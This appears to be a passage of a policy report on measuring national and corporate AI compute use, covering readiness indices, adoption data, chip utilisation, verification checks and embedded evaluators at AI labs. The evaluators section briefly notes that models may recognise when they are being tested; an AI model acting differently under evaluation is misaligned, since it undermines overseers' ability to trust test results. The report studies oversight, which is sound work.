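Country A leads with equal weights, but Country B leads if skills count double. Ding would presumably prefer the second weighting, since he thinks skills determine how fast a technology spreads. Equal weighting is also a judgment, because it treats a unit of regulation as worth exactly as much as a unit of skill.

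Averaging also lets a strength make up for a weakness. A country that scores 1.0 on three categories and 0.1 on skills gets an average of 0.78, which would put it near the top of most lists. But if hardly anyone there can work with AI, its infrastructure will do little good. Multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root gives 0.56, which penalises the weak category much more. This method suits analysts who think a country's results depend on its worst bottleneck, but one bad piece of data can ruin a country's score.

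Most of the indicators measure inputs, such as internet connections, graduates and laws, so a country can raise its readiness score by passing an AI law that nobody enforces. Kitchen makes the same complaint about military spending, which goes up when a project runs over budget or officials steal the money.

The OECD's blueprint for national AI compute is narrower. It is a list of questions for planners about capacity (how much compute is available and used), effectiveness (matters such as skills and access) and resilience (security, sovereignty and sustainability). It doesn't combine these into one score, so two governments can't use it to settle which of them is ahead. It is more likely to show that a country has bought a supercomputer without training people to use it.

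Kitchen accepts that combining indicators works better for measuring one field than for measuring a country's overall power, particularly in economics and technology, where many of the components have a price. An analyst still has to decide what kind of lead matters. If the most advanced country takes most of the gains, a follower's distance from the frontier is important. If every country can benefit from the same open models, a country's rank hardly matters, and it is more useful to measure whether its own firms are doing better than last year.

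He also warns that officials may start working to raise the score. During the Vietnam War, the US defense department under Robert McNamara used counts of enemy dead as a key measure of success, which distorted the military's behaviour. Chinese local governments similarly judged data centres by the number of racks installed.

### Who uses AI, and how much

Data on actual use avoid some of these problems. Microsoft estimates the share of each country's working-age population that uses AI. It starts from activity on its products and adjusts for its share of devices and for internet access. In Microsoft's January 2026 report, the United Arab Emirates led with about 64%, while the United States had about 28%.

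Microsoft's figure counts someone who asks one question the same as a programmer who runs agents all day, so it doesn't show that the Emirates got more than twice as much from AI per person. It also relies on Microsoft's corrections for people who use other companies' products, and those corrections are probably least reliable where few people use Microsoft's own.

Anthropic's Economic Index has more detail on what people do. It sorts conversations with Claude by type of task and compares countries with this ratio:

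usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population

A country with 2% of the world's working-age people and 6% of Claude use would score 3. The index covers only Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China, so a low score may mean that people use ChatGPT or DeepSeek instead.

In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms, which isn't limited to one product, the share saying they used AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. Both figures come from the same question, so they can be compared. The bureau had previously asked a narrower question, about using AI to produce goods or services, and got much lower numbers.

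An increase of four percentage points in eight months is substantial, but the survey's headline figure counts every firm equally. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 10 workers each and 10 firms with 500 each. If 15 of the small firms and 7 of the large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 22%, and those firms employ 62% of all workers. If 22 small firms and no large ones use it, the rate is still 22%, but those firms employ only 4%.

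The adoption rate also leaves out how much of a firm's work involves AI. A rough formula for the effect on the whole economy is:

gain in output ≈ share of output from firms that use AI × share of their work done with AI × average gain on that work

Take a country where firms that use AI produce 22% of output, do 10% of their work with it and get 25% more from that work. National output rises by about 0.55%. In another country those firms produce only 15% of output but do 30% of their work with AI. With the same gain of 25%, output there rises by about 1.1%. The country with the lower adoption rate benefits twice as much. (All of these numbers are invented apart from the 22%, which here stands for a share of output rather than of firms.)

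Seow, a historian of technology who contributed to Drezner and colleagues' roundtable, adds that states and organisations choose what counts as successful uptake. A system can look complete to outsiders even when the people meant to use it do so unevenly or not at all. A manager answering a survey may report that the company uses AI because it bought a licence, ran a trial that ended months ago, or has a tool that every employee uses daily.

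### More use, but no more firms reporting profits

McKinsey's 2026 survey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their profits, about the same as a year earlier. Yet over the same period, the share of companies with revenue above $1 billion that were expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40%.

One possible explanation is the delay that Ding and Solow describe. A firm has to pay for software, training and reorganisation before it benefits, so its profits may stay flat or even fall in the first years. The studies of individual productivity also suggest that much of the time saved on one task is lost at the next stage.

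Profit is an imperfect measure of the benefit to a country, though. If every insurer uses AI to handle claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to cut prices, so that customers pay less but profits stay the same. A firm can also increase its profit by using AI to win customers from another firm, without any increase in total output.

The 37% also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A company that gained 0.1% counts the same as one that gained 20%, so total gains could have grown a lot without changing the share. The figure relies on managers knowing which part of their profit came from AI, and few companies can compare themselves with an identical company that didn't use it.

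Productivity statistics would be better evidence than either adoption or profit, but they arrive late, and a change in them can have many causes. Economists could better isolate AI's effect by comparing output per worker at similar firms that gained access to AI at different times. A country that regularly collected such data would learn much more about its own use of AI than it could from any international index.

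### Whether any index predicts results

Beckley's measure has had some success in predicting wars and disputes. AI readiness indices have no comparable record of predicting which countries later gain more from AI. They are too new to test properly, since the IMF's dates only from 2024 and the benefits of a general-purpose technology may take decades to appear.

Researchers can already run a weaker test by checking whether readiness scores from 2024 predict how fast firms adopted AI over the next two years. The scores would have to predict this better than GDP per person alone. Rich countries tend to have good internet connections, many graduates and more AI users, so an index that simply puts rich countries first will seem accurate without adding any information.

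Ding's statistical work passes part of this test, because it links the training of software engineers to the spread of computers across many countries. But the outcome it measures is diffusion, not economic leadership. To argue that diffusion leads to economic leadership, he relies mostly on a few historical cases, in which the countries also differed in many other ways.

Drezner worries that a theory with such long delays is of little use to politicians, who won't be in office when the results appear. That is a fair objection to using the theory as a forecast, but a government can still check intermediate steps within a year or two, such as whether small firms can hire people who know how to install AI.

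### Ministries and armies

A country's economy and its government can differ greatly in how well they use AI. Tellis and colleagues argue that a society's technical advances become national power only if the state is at least minimally efficient. Private firms might be excellent at using AI while government ministries still work from paper files. The government can also be ahead of private firms if it concentrates its best engineers in the armed forces.

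The US Government Accountability Office found that reported uses of AI at 11 federal agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. Like chip counts, these totals don't show whether the AI works. An entry may be a tool that a whole agency relies on or a small trial.

Britain has published better evidence. In late 2024 the government gave about 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or around 6% of their working time. Their estimate is likely to be too high, for the same reasons as programmers' estimates.

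The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own Copilot trial from the same period more critically. Staff with the assistant wrote summaries and emails faster and better than staff without it. They were slower and less accurate when analysing data in spreadsheets, and they made presentations faster but of lower quality. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. The trial used 2024 tools, and a current model would probably do better on the spreadsheets. But productivity would still be hard to measure, because a ministry has no sales figures and often can't tell how much it produces.

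Armed forces' use of AI is even harder to judge. The best-known claim is about Maven, a US military system that uses AI to find and organise possible targets. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps believed about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting team of some 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the corps made the estimate itself and compared exercises with a real war. Choosing targets quickly also doesn't mean choosing the right ones, and speed helps little if the army runs out of shells. But the corps had spent years testing the system in exercises and changing how its staff worked. In Tellis and colleagues' terms, it had become better at converting resources into capability, which another unit with the same software might not have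 done.

Kitchen recommends war games and similar simulations because they show how people use what they have and how an opponent responds. An army could run the same exercise with and without an AI system, using comparable teams, and judge the quality of their decisions as well as their speed. A ministry could give half of its teams a new AI tool and count the correct decisions each half makes on a backlog of real applications. Either test would cost far less than equipping the whole organisation with AI that its staff can't use.

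## Measuring use when the actor controls the evidence

Regulators, treaty partners and intelligence analysts usually can't see all the results of an actor's AI use, because the company or state they are judging owns the buildings, keeps the records and employs the witnesses. A ministry that tests an AI tool on its own staff doesn't have this problem. Outsiders can often tell whether an actor's chips are running. It is harder to tell whether the chips are training models or serving them, and hardest to tell whether the work is any good.

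### What each kind of evidence can tell apart

| Evidence | Running or idle | Training or inference | Useful work or waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw and heat | Yes, roughly | Only with other signals | No |
| Cloud billing | Shows rental, not use | Only indirectly | No |
| Chip telemetry | Yes | Usually | Reveals slow jobs, not pointless ones |
| Workload records | Yes | Yes | Reveals crashes and repeats |
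| Staff interviews | Roughly | Yes | Yes, if staff speak freely |
| Published models and papers | No | Little | Yes, for the work that led to them |

Physical evidence is the easiest to get without permission. The Information reports that employees of a rival data-centre company flew over xAI's Memphis site and took photographs to learn about its operations. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat.

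Meter readings are more precise. If an analyst knows how much power a site draws when its chips are idle and when they are all working hard, a rough estimate is:

share of chips busy ≈ (power now − idle power) ÷ (full power − idle power)

Suppose a site draws 30 megawatts when idle, 100 at full load and 79 today. The formula gives 70%. But the same reading would fit a site where every chip is busy with fairly undemanding work, so the 70% estimates the average load.

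The pattern of power use over time is limited evidence of the type of work being done. A single large training run can keep power use high for weeks, while a research fleet's use is less even. The Information describes inference as more predictable than training. Climate simulations and financial models can also look like AI training on a meter, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Small runs are even harder to notice. Training BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is enough for around 100 H100s and would hardly register at a site that draws hundreds of megawatts.

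Cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they use. These records are good evidence of control, but a customer can pay for a chip and leave it idle. Each provider also sees only its own customers, and a company has no billing records for chips it owns. Billing records would therefore cover nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute and very little of Google's.

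An operator can use chip telemetry to see whether a busy chip is calculating or mostly waiting. An H100, for example, has built-in counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use. The readings don't show whether a calculation is new or repeated. An outsider also has to trust the operator's copy of them, because the counters are meant for debugging and have little protection against tampering.

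Workload records list each job, the chips it used and whether it crashed. An observer without access to them can try to infer the type of job from other signals. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, most alarms can be false if few of the jobs are AI training. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time about every kind of job, and a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 200 are AI training. It will flag 190 of the 200, but also 490 of the other 9,800, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when an operator is trying to mislead it.

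Staff can explain why a job ran and whether anyone used the result, which meters can't record. Published models are the best evidence of success, because anyone can test them. A developer can exaggerate its results in a paper, but it can't make downloadable weights score higher in somebody else's test unless it trained the model on the test questions. However, developers rarely publish their failures, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that many frontier companies stopped disclosing their main training compute in 2024.

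### Why good and bad runs look alike

Two developers could train the same model on the same number of chips, one using carefully chosen text and the other using text that a software fault has scrambled. If they processed the same number of tokens at the same speed, their power draw, heat output, cloud bill and model FLOP utilisation (MFU) would be the same, but only the first would get a useful model.

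Physical evidence is strongest at the start of the path from chips to results. An inspector can count chips, and a meter can show that they are drawing power. An analyst needs readings from inside the machines to judge the calculation, and somebody has to test the model itself. Whether a company or ministry benefited from the model depends on people who may work hundreds of miles from the data centre.

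Anthropic now uses Colossus 1 for inference, according to Tom's Hardware. The chips may be doing much more valuable work than they did for xAI, but the building would look the same from a plane.

An analyst can use the models an actor has released to set a lower limit on its useful work. A developer that runs 100,000 H100s for a year at an MFU of 40% performs about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the final training runs of its released models took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the analyst can be confident that about 16% of the total produced something. The analyst can't tell from the electricity bill whether the other 84% went to customers' requests, good experiments or mistakes.

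"Waste" is also hard to define. A failed experiment may keep a developer from making the same mistake in a far larger run. The staff may not know for months whether the experiment was worth doing, and an inspector who sees only the job's record is unlikely to know sooner.

### Who gains from a wrong figure

Distortion can start inside the company. benchmark.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy. Wąskie gardła hamują rozwój*, which relays reporting by The Information, explains that some researchers inflate their chip use because a team whose chips look idle may lose them to another team. That would give the teams described in *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* a motive for repeating finished tests. Both accounts rely on The Information's reporting, so they don't confirm each other, but the incentive would exist at any company that moves chips to the busiest teams.

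Inflated usage figures can mislead outsiders even if the company's managers are honest. Suppose a team needs its chips 60% of the time and fills another 30% with repeated work. The logs show 90%, and the managers report that figure to a regulator in good faith. An auditor could look for identical jobs, but researchers also repeat experiments for good reasons, such as checking that a result wasn't luck.

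A company that wants investment or more chips has reason to make its fleet look full and productive, while one facing regulation may prefer to look less capable. If a rule depends on how much compute went into a model, the developer might claim that much of that compute was wasted. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could also understate how much of their research is done by AI, for fear of government intervention. A regulator can't simply dismiss a claim of waste, though, because xAI's 11% suggests that large losses do happen.

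States have the same mixed motives. A government may overstate its success to impress voters or rivals, and understate it when it wants aid or hopes that a rival will relax. Its own information may also be wrong. Chinese local officials whose careers depended on how many racks were installed had little reason to tell Beijing that nobody was using the racks.

An admission that hurts the speaker usually deserves more weight than a boast. One example is Michael Nicolls's memo to xAI's staff, which he presumably didn't expect outsiders to read. Even there, he had a motive to make things look bad, since a new president benefits if people think he started from a low point. Analysts can also compare what an actor tells different audiences. A company that tells investors its chips are fully and productively used will have trouble telling a regulator that most of the work was useless.

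### What developers could disclose

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI is taking over AI research. Metric 12 would be the most useful here. A developer would report how much of its compute, in FLOP, goes to each of these uses:

- the successive stages of training (pre-training, mid-training and post-training)
- evaluation
- experiments
- internal inference, such as coding agents that its own staff use
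- service to customers

They rate its feasibility as moderate to high because large developers already track compute closely to control costs and plan training runs months ahead. The main difficulty is deciding how to categorize each job.

Reinforcement learning shows why that is difficult. Most of the chips in a reinforcement learning run may be doing inference. In Reflection AI's run, about 80% were. Suppose two developers each use 30% of their compute for reinforcement learning. One reports all of it as post-training, while the other reports 6% as post-training and 24% as internal inference. Their figures look very different even though they use their compute in the same way. Chan and colleagues suggest that software could label jobs automatically, but companies would still have to agree on the labels.

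Reporting money instead of FLOP introduces another error. Epoch AI estimates how developers divide their spending and notes that experiments usually use chips less efficiently than final training runs. If a developer spends 60% of its research compute budget on experiments at an MFU of 15%, and 40% on final runs at an MFU of 40%, experiments account for only 36% of the FLOP.

Some companies have disclosed figures like these. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites Google's statement that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and a 65% share that Meta reported for its language model in 2022. These figures are old and cover different things, so they are weak evidence about either company today, but they show that large companies can work out such a split.

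Chan and colleagues rate the commercial sensitivity of metric 12 as high because rivals could learn from it how much compute a developer has and how productively its researchers use that compute. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. With five large developers, each could still subtract its own figure and learn the total for the other four, but not how that total divides among them.

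A simpler option is metric 13, the share of research spending that goes on compute:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of measuring capital share as high and its sensitivity as only moderate, because companies already have the numbers in their accounts. Capital share is much weaker as evidence of effective use. A developer that spends $3 billion on compute for research and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%, whether it uses the chips well or wastes half of them. If it wasted chips and then rented more, its capital share would rise.

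Metric 12 doesn't measure quality either. It could show that a developer uses half its compute for experiments, but not whether the developer learned anything from them. An analyst could judge quality better by combining it with metric 5, which tracks how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same test score. If one developer's requirement falls faster than a rival's and both use the same share of compute for experiments, its experiments are probably better, though it may also be copying more from others.

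### Which technical checks are ready

Self-reported figures are more useful if somebody can check them. Ansari's two 2026 reviews rate how ready the technology for checking them is, on a scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". The April review covers hardware and mainly concerns training. The September review, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), covers inference.

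| Check | Review | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Hardware | Deployable | Leave out chips a company owns |
| Power monitoring | Hardware | Deployable for rough detection | Can't identify AI work by itself |
| Workload classification | Hardware | Deployable if the operator cooperates | Untested against deception |
| Physical inspection | Hardware | Deployable | Takes many people and isn't continuous |
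| Metering on the chip | Hardware | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Proof of training | Hardware | Requires R&D | Nothing ready for the largest runs |
| Token accounting | Inference | Deployable | The provider keeps the count |
| Proof that a request ran in a secure enclave | Inference | Near-term | Major model services don't offer it to customers |
| Energy use per request | Inference | Speculative | No provider offers it |

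Meters built into chips would count operations, and a chip's owner couldn't easily alter the count. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and that the chips would take another four years to become common. Even if work had started in April 2026, few inspectors could rely on such meters before late 2031.

Proof of training works more like a financial audit. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. An inspector then repeats some of the stretches between copies and checks that each produces the next saved copy. If 5% of the stretches were false and the inspector repeated 50 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The inspector would need chips that both parties trust, and researchers haven't yet shown that the existing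 methods are secure. Even a perfect version would prove only that the developer did the calculation, so a run on scrambled text would pass.

Ansari finds that none of the 20 mechanisms in the inference review would be adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself. The review rates 15 of them as deployable, but this means only that a major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology. With token accounting, for example, a customer can compare the provider's count with the text it received, but a foreign government has only the provider's total. Similarly, records of where a request ran show the region the provider sent it to, not the chips that answered it.

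Secure enclaves are protected areas of a chip that can prove which program is running. The April review rates them as requiring R&D for frontier training runs, while the September review rates them as near-term for serving requests. A frontier training run takes thousands of chips, whereas serving a request can take a few, and the enclaves on Nvidia's H100s didn't yet work across several GPUs when Ansari wrote the April review.

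These ratings are one researcher's judgement of public literature. For the inference review, a second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two. The agreement is reassuring, but the test was small. Chip makers and intelligence agencies may also have unpublished technology.

The methods that are ready to use mostly suit a regulator that can order a domestic company to open its records. They are much less useful between treaty partners who distrust each other. Periodic inspections of data centres are an exception, since they are possible with today's technology. But Ansari also cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level adds short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous checks for deception. The framework's creators say this level isn't yet feasible.

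### Setting a task and watching

An observer could avoid much of this uncertainty by setting the actor a task. Suppose inspectors give a developer 1,000 of its own H100s for 24 hours, supply the text, and ask it to train a model with 7 billion parameters. The developer would train on about 814 billion tokens at an MFU of 40%, but only about 224 billion at 11%. The inspectors could then test the finished model on questions that the developer hasn't seen, to learn something about its methods as well as its speed.

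A good result is strong evidence of ability, because an actor can't perform better than it is able to. A poor result is much weaker evidence, since an actor that wants to look weak can send its worst engineers. The test is therefore most useful when the actor has a reason to do well, such as when a government offers public compute to whoever uses it best. It could also help check claims by a company or state that wants the prestige of being ahead.

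The result would show what the actor can do with its best team for one day, not how it normally uses its fleet. It also wouldn't show whether the actor can manage 100,000 chips, since some faults appear only on large clusters. Nor would it show anything about the actor's own data, because the inspectors supplied the data used.

Parts of such a test exist. Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can serve, and METR asked people in a pilot to speed up the same program with different models. In both cases, the evaluators could set the conditions themselves. None of the 40 mechanisms in Ansari's reviews gives a developer or state a set training task. The closest is reporting the results of capability tests, which concerns the finished model. A government that wanted this evidence would probably have to design the test itself.

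### Evaluators inside the laboratories

By late 2026 outsiders had begun to get a closer view of two American developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release is no longer enough, because developers may use it internally long before then, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo, which tests models for signs of deception, was writing about safety and hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself. But the first two points also apply to measuring effective use, because outsiders cannot tell from a released model how a developer's own staff use AI or how much compute went into the model.

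Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio. It says it can't share some information publicly, such as compute and training information, but that evaluators will see such details and publish their reasoned conclusions.

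METR's earlier estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving shows that inside access can add useful evidence, since no outsider could have calculated it from power use or published models. But because of the redactions, the public has to rely on METR's judgement, as shareholders rely on an auditor.

OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but finds that they have less access than employees. Each group has a defined subject, Apollo's team of six has four months, and the terms allow redactions and limit what evaluators can publish from conversations with staff. An evaluator may learn a lot about a narrow subject and still be unable to say how OpenAI uses most of its compute.

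A common complaint is that the teams are too small. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He is probably right about a full safety review. But six people with complete job records could probably answer a much narrower question, such as how the company divides its compute, from a sample, though only if the company let them choose the sample.

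The evaluators' lack of independence is a more serious problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the arrangements are voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Nonprofits with their own funding would avoid that conflict but would still need the company's permission to stay.

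Interviews depend on staff feeling safe to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. If staff believe the account, they are less likely to answer honestly when an evaluator asks whether a team wasted its chips.

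These evaluators mainly look for dangers, not inefficiency. A government could ask for the same kind of access to find out how well a developer uses its compute, and at home it could require that access by law. Abroad, it would need the other state's consent, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for its nuclear inspections.

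## Choosing a measure for a policy decision

An official deciding on a chip export or a safety rule usually needs to assess only one or two of the steps between an actor's chips and its results. The official still has to know how the steps combine and how long the actor's current performance is likely to last.

### Two developers

Suppose developer A has 500,000 H100s, keeps 80% of them running and reaches a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 11%. Developer B has 200,000, keeps 90% running and reaches 40%. Multiplying the three numbers gives the number of chips that would do the same work at full rated speed:

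A: 500,000 × 80% × 11% = 44,000

B: 200,000 × 90% × 40% = 72,000

B does about 1.6 times as much useful calculation as A with two-fifths as many chips. If A raised its MFU to 40%, its total would be 160,000, more than double B's. A would match B at an MFU of 18%.

An analyst would have to estimate all six numbers. Suppose each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent. Some of them will then cancel out, so for n estimates:

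combined uncertainty = 1.5^√n

Each developer's total depends on three estimates and is uncertain by a factor of about 2. The comparison depends on all six and is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, so B might really do anywhere from 0.6 to 4.4 times as much useful calculation as A. If the factor of 1.5 describes a 90% range, there is about a 79% chance that B is ahead. That favours B but doesn't establish its lead. (The example is slightly unrealistic, because a true share of running chips can't be 1.5 times 90%.)

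Exact chip counts for both developers would only reduce the uncertainty in the comparison from a factor of 2.7 to 2.25. To be confident of B's lead, the analyst would need each of the six estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about 1.2.

Errors are not always independent, though. If an analyst uses the wrong number format for both MFU figures, both totals are wrong by the same factor and the comparison is still valid. But if A exaggerates everything it tells investors, its three errors are all in the same direction and could combine to a factor of 3.4.

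The value of B's lead also depends on how B uses it. Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope at which 1.6 times as much training compute would raise a test score from 50% to only about 54%. If B used the compute to run a finished model instead, 1.6 times the capacity could serve 1.6 times as many customers.

### Multiply, average or take the weakest step

Multiplying the shares works when each step passes on a share of what the previous step delivered, but it gives too high a figure when the slowest part holds back everything else. When SpaceX tried to join Colossus 1 to two other sites for training, the combined cluster ran closer to the speed of its slowest hardware than its fastest, according to Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, citing Bloomberg.

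If a developer splits one job equally between 100,000 new chips and 100,000 old ones that are half as fast, the new chips finish their share early and sit idle. The cluster then does only as much work as the new chips would have done alone. Software that gave the slower chips less to do would recover some of the loss.

Weak demand can also limit how much a developer gains from adding chips to serve a model. Bug.hr reports that downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April, although a controversy over sexualised images had inflated the January figure.

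To average the three numbers for A and B, an analyst could score each from 0 to 1, dividing the chip count by 500,000 and the MFU by 40%. The last column below is for a version of A whose training software doesn't work, so its MFU is zero.

| Method | A | B | A with broken software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (chips at full rated speed) | 44,000 | 72,000 | 0 |
| Lowest of the three scores | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0 |
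| Average of the three scores | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Average with chips counted twice | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

B ranks first under three of the methods, but A ranks first if chips count twice. Counting chips twice also puts a developer that can't train anything ahead of B.

Averaging scores can hide a critical weakness when the actor needs every item being averaged. It is reasonable when the items are separate activities, such as a country's use of AI in hospitals, farms and banks, because a failure in banks doesn't stop hospitals from using AI.

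The lowest score is most useful to the developers themselves, because A can see from it that its problem is low MFU, and B can see that it needs more chips. It is a poor way to compare them, because A could double its stock of chips and still score 0.28.

### The case for counting chips

Sastry and colleagues compare the inputs to AI by how easily outsiders can detect, withhold and measure them, and by how few suppliers they have. They rate compute high on all four. They rate talent medium on three and low on ease of measurement, partly because common measures of scientists, such as citation counts, differ between fields and favour older researchers. Two developers who share a chip must also split its speed, whereas both can use the same published algorithm at once.

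The number of chips limits how much computation is possible, and that limit can matter more than present performance. If every chip ran at an MFU of 40%, A would get 200,000 chips' worth of work and B only 80,000. B is already close to its limit and would need more hardware to do much more.

Compute has also been a fair guide to who could reproduce a leading model. According to Sastry and colleagues, the first organisations to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had a lot of compute or had large grants from organisations that did. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that the holder of the most compute gains at every stage, because it can train larger models, serve more users and run more experiments. She cites DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. His view deserves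 some weight, since DeepSeek is known for using its chips well.

Chips also keep their value when their owner uses them badly. The owner can improve its software or, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1, rent the chips to somebody who can use them. A government could combine several developers' chips in one project, an option that Sastry and colleagues discuss. An official who dismissed A because of its 11% would overlook these possibilities.

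### What chip counts miss

A count ranks A well above B, so anyone who relied on it to get results this month would choose the wrong developer. A count can also miss small developers entirely. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI's o1. R1 performed about as well as o1 and, according to Egan, used much less compute than comparable Western models.

Egan regards this as consistent with known trends, since the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. But at that rate, four months would save only about 30% of the compute. A much larger saving over o1 would need another explanation, such as better methods or copying, neither of which a chip count would reveal. Egan notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek benefited from OpenAI's know-how.

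The same trend weakens the upper limit, because that limit applies to calculation, not results. If the calculation needed for a given result halves every eight months, then after two years a fixed stock of chips can produce results that once took eight times as much calculation.

Counting chips can encourage wasteful building, as it did among China's local governments. Measuring use creates bad incentives too, since a team can repeat finished tests to increase its recorded use, and a developer can choose a dense model just to raise its model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Both kinds of measure are open to manipulation if the actor knows that money or permission depends on the result.

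### How fast poor use improves

The choice between chip count and present use depends mostly on how long a developer like A will stay at 11%. Chip count is the better guide to next year if the developer needs three months to improve, and present use is the better guide if it needs three years.

Crashes and stoppages seem to be the quickest problem to fix. Reflection raised its goodput from 73% to 92% within one three-week run. *MAI-1*, a reference page on Microsoft's models, quotes the company's technical report on a run with 8,192 GPUs. The run was larger than Microsoft's earlier ones but lost less time, with a goodput of 90% and 51 lost hours in about 510. The largest remaining loss was 18 hours of slow running, whose causes included network faults and a shortage of memory. Slowdowns like these are harder to remove than crashes because they have many small causes.

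Slow training software can also improve a lot on the same chips. Huawei raised its MFU by 59% for one sparse model, and the Shenzhen institute nearly tripled its own with the T-Rex software. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), published in the same month as Huawei's 59% result, reports further improvements that raised MFU by 35% on a different model. The publication dates suggest quick progress but don't show how long the engineering took. Successes are also more likely to be published than failures.

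Software engineers can't fix some hardware problems. Constantin reports that Colossus 1 had an ageing network and was more than 10 miles from the sites that SpaceX wanted to connect it to. SpaceX switched the user to Anthropic instead, which took about a month. Anthropic uses the chips to serve Claude, so slow links to distant sites matter much less.

Buildings take longer. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* estimates that xAI went from buying a warehouse to having about 200 megawatts of cooling in six months, and that a similar project took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. That is enough cooling for around 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, or about 278,000 H100-equivalents.

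Weak research may be the slowest problem to fix. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta rebuilt its whole AI organisation after its Llama 4 model failed in 2025. Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI, largely to hire its chief executive and his best staff, and offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. About a year after the failure, it was still spending heavily to catch up.

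If A's problem is mainly software, it could plausibly catch B within months, because the 18% it needs is no more than Reflection averaged and less than the 20% in Microsoft's run. A is much less certain to reach 40%. If it did, B would need about 244,000 more H100s to match it, nearly as much compute as xAI's new site could cool. Adding them would take B at least six months at xAI's speed, and more than a year at the speed of xAI's rivals. But if A's main weakness is its research, its extra calculation may produce mediocre models for a long time.

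### Which use matters for which decision

When a decision is hard to reverse, an official should give more weight to the best performance an actor could achieve. Measuring present performance is enough for a decision the official can revisit in a few months.

| Decision | Use that matters | Suitable measure | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for large models | Present | Training FLOP, then tests of the model | Dangerous models escape, or harmless ones face extra duties |
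| Chip exports | Maximum over the chips' working life | Chips owned and rented, at a good MFU | A rival keeps the chips, or sellers lose customers |
| Estimates of a national lead | Present and near-term, kept separate | Model quality, serving capacity, use by firms | Complacency, or a needless race |
| Misuse risk | Maximum for a skilled user | Uplift with strong elicitation | Serious harm, or lost access for honest users |
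| Public compute | Near-term | Extra useful work per chip-hour | Wasted chip time until the next allocation |

### Rules based on training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Ansari lists this threshold as still in force in September 2026. The United States had a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP under an executive order, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing.

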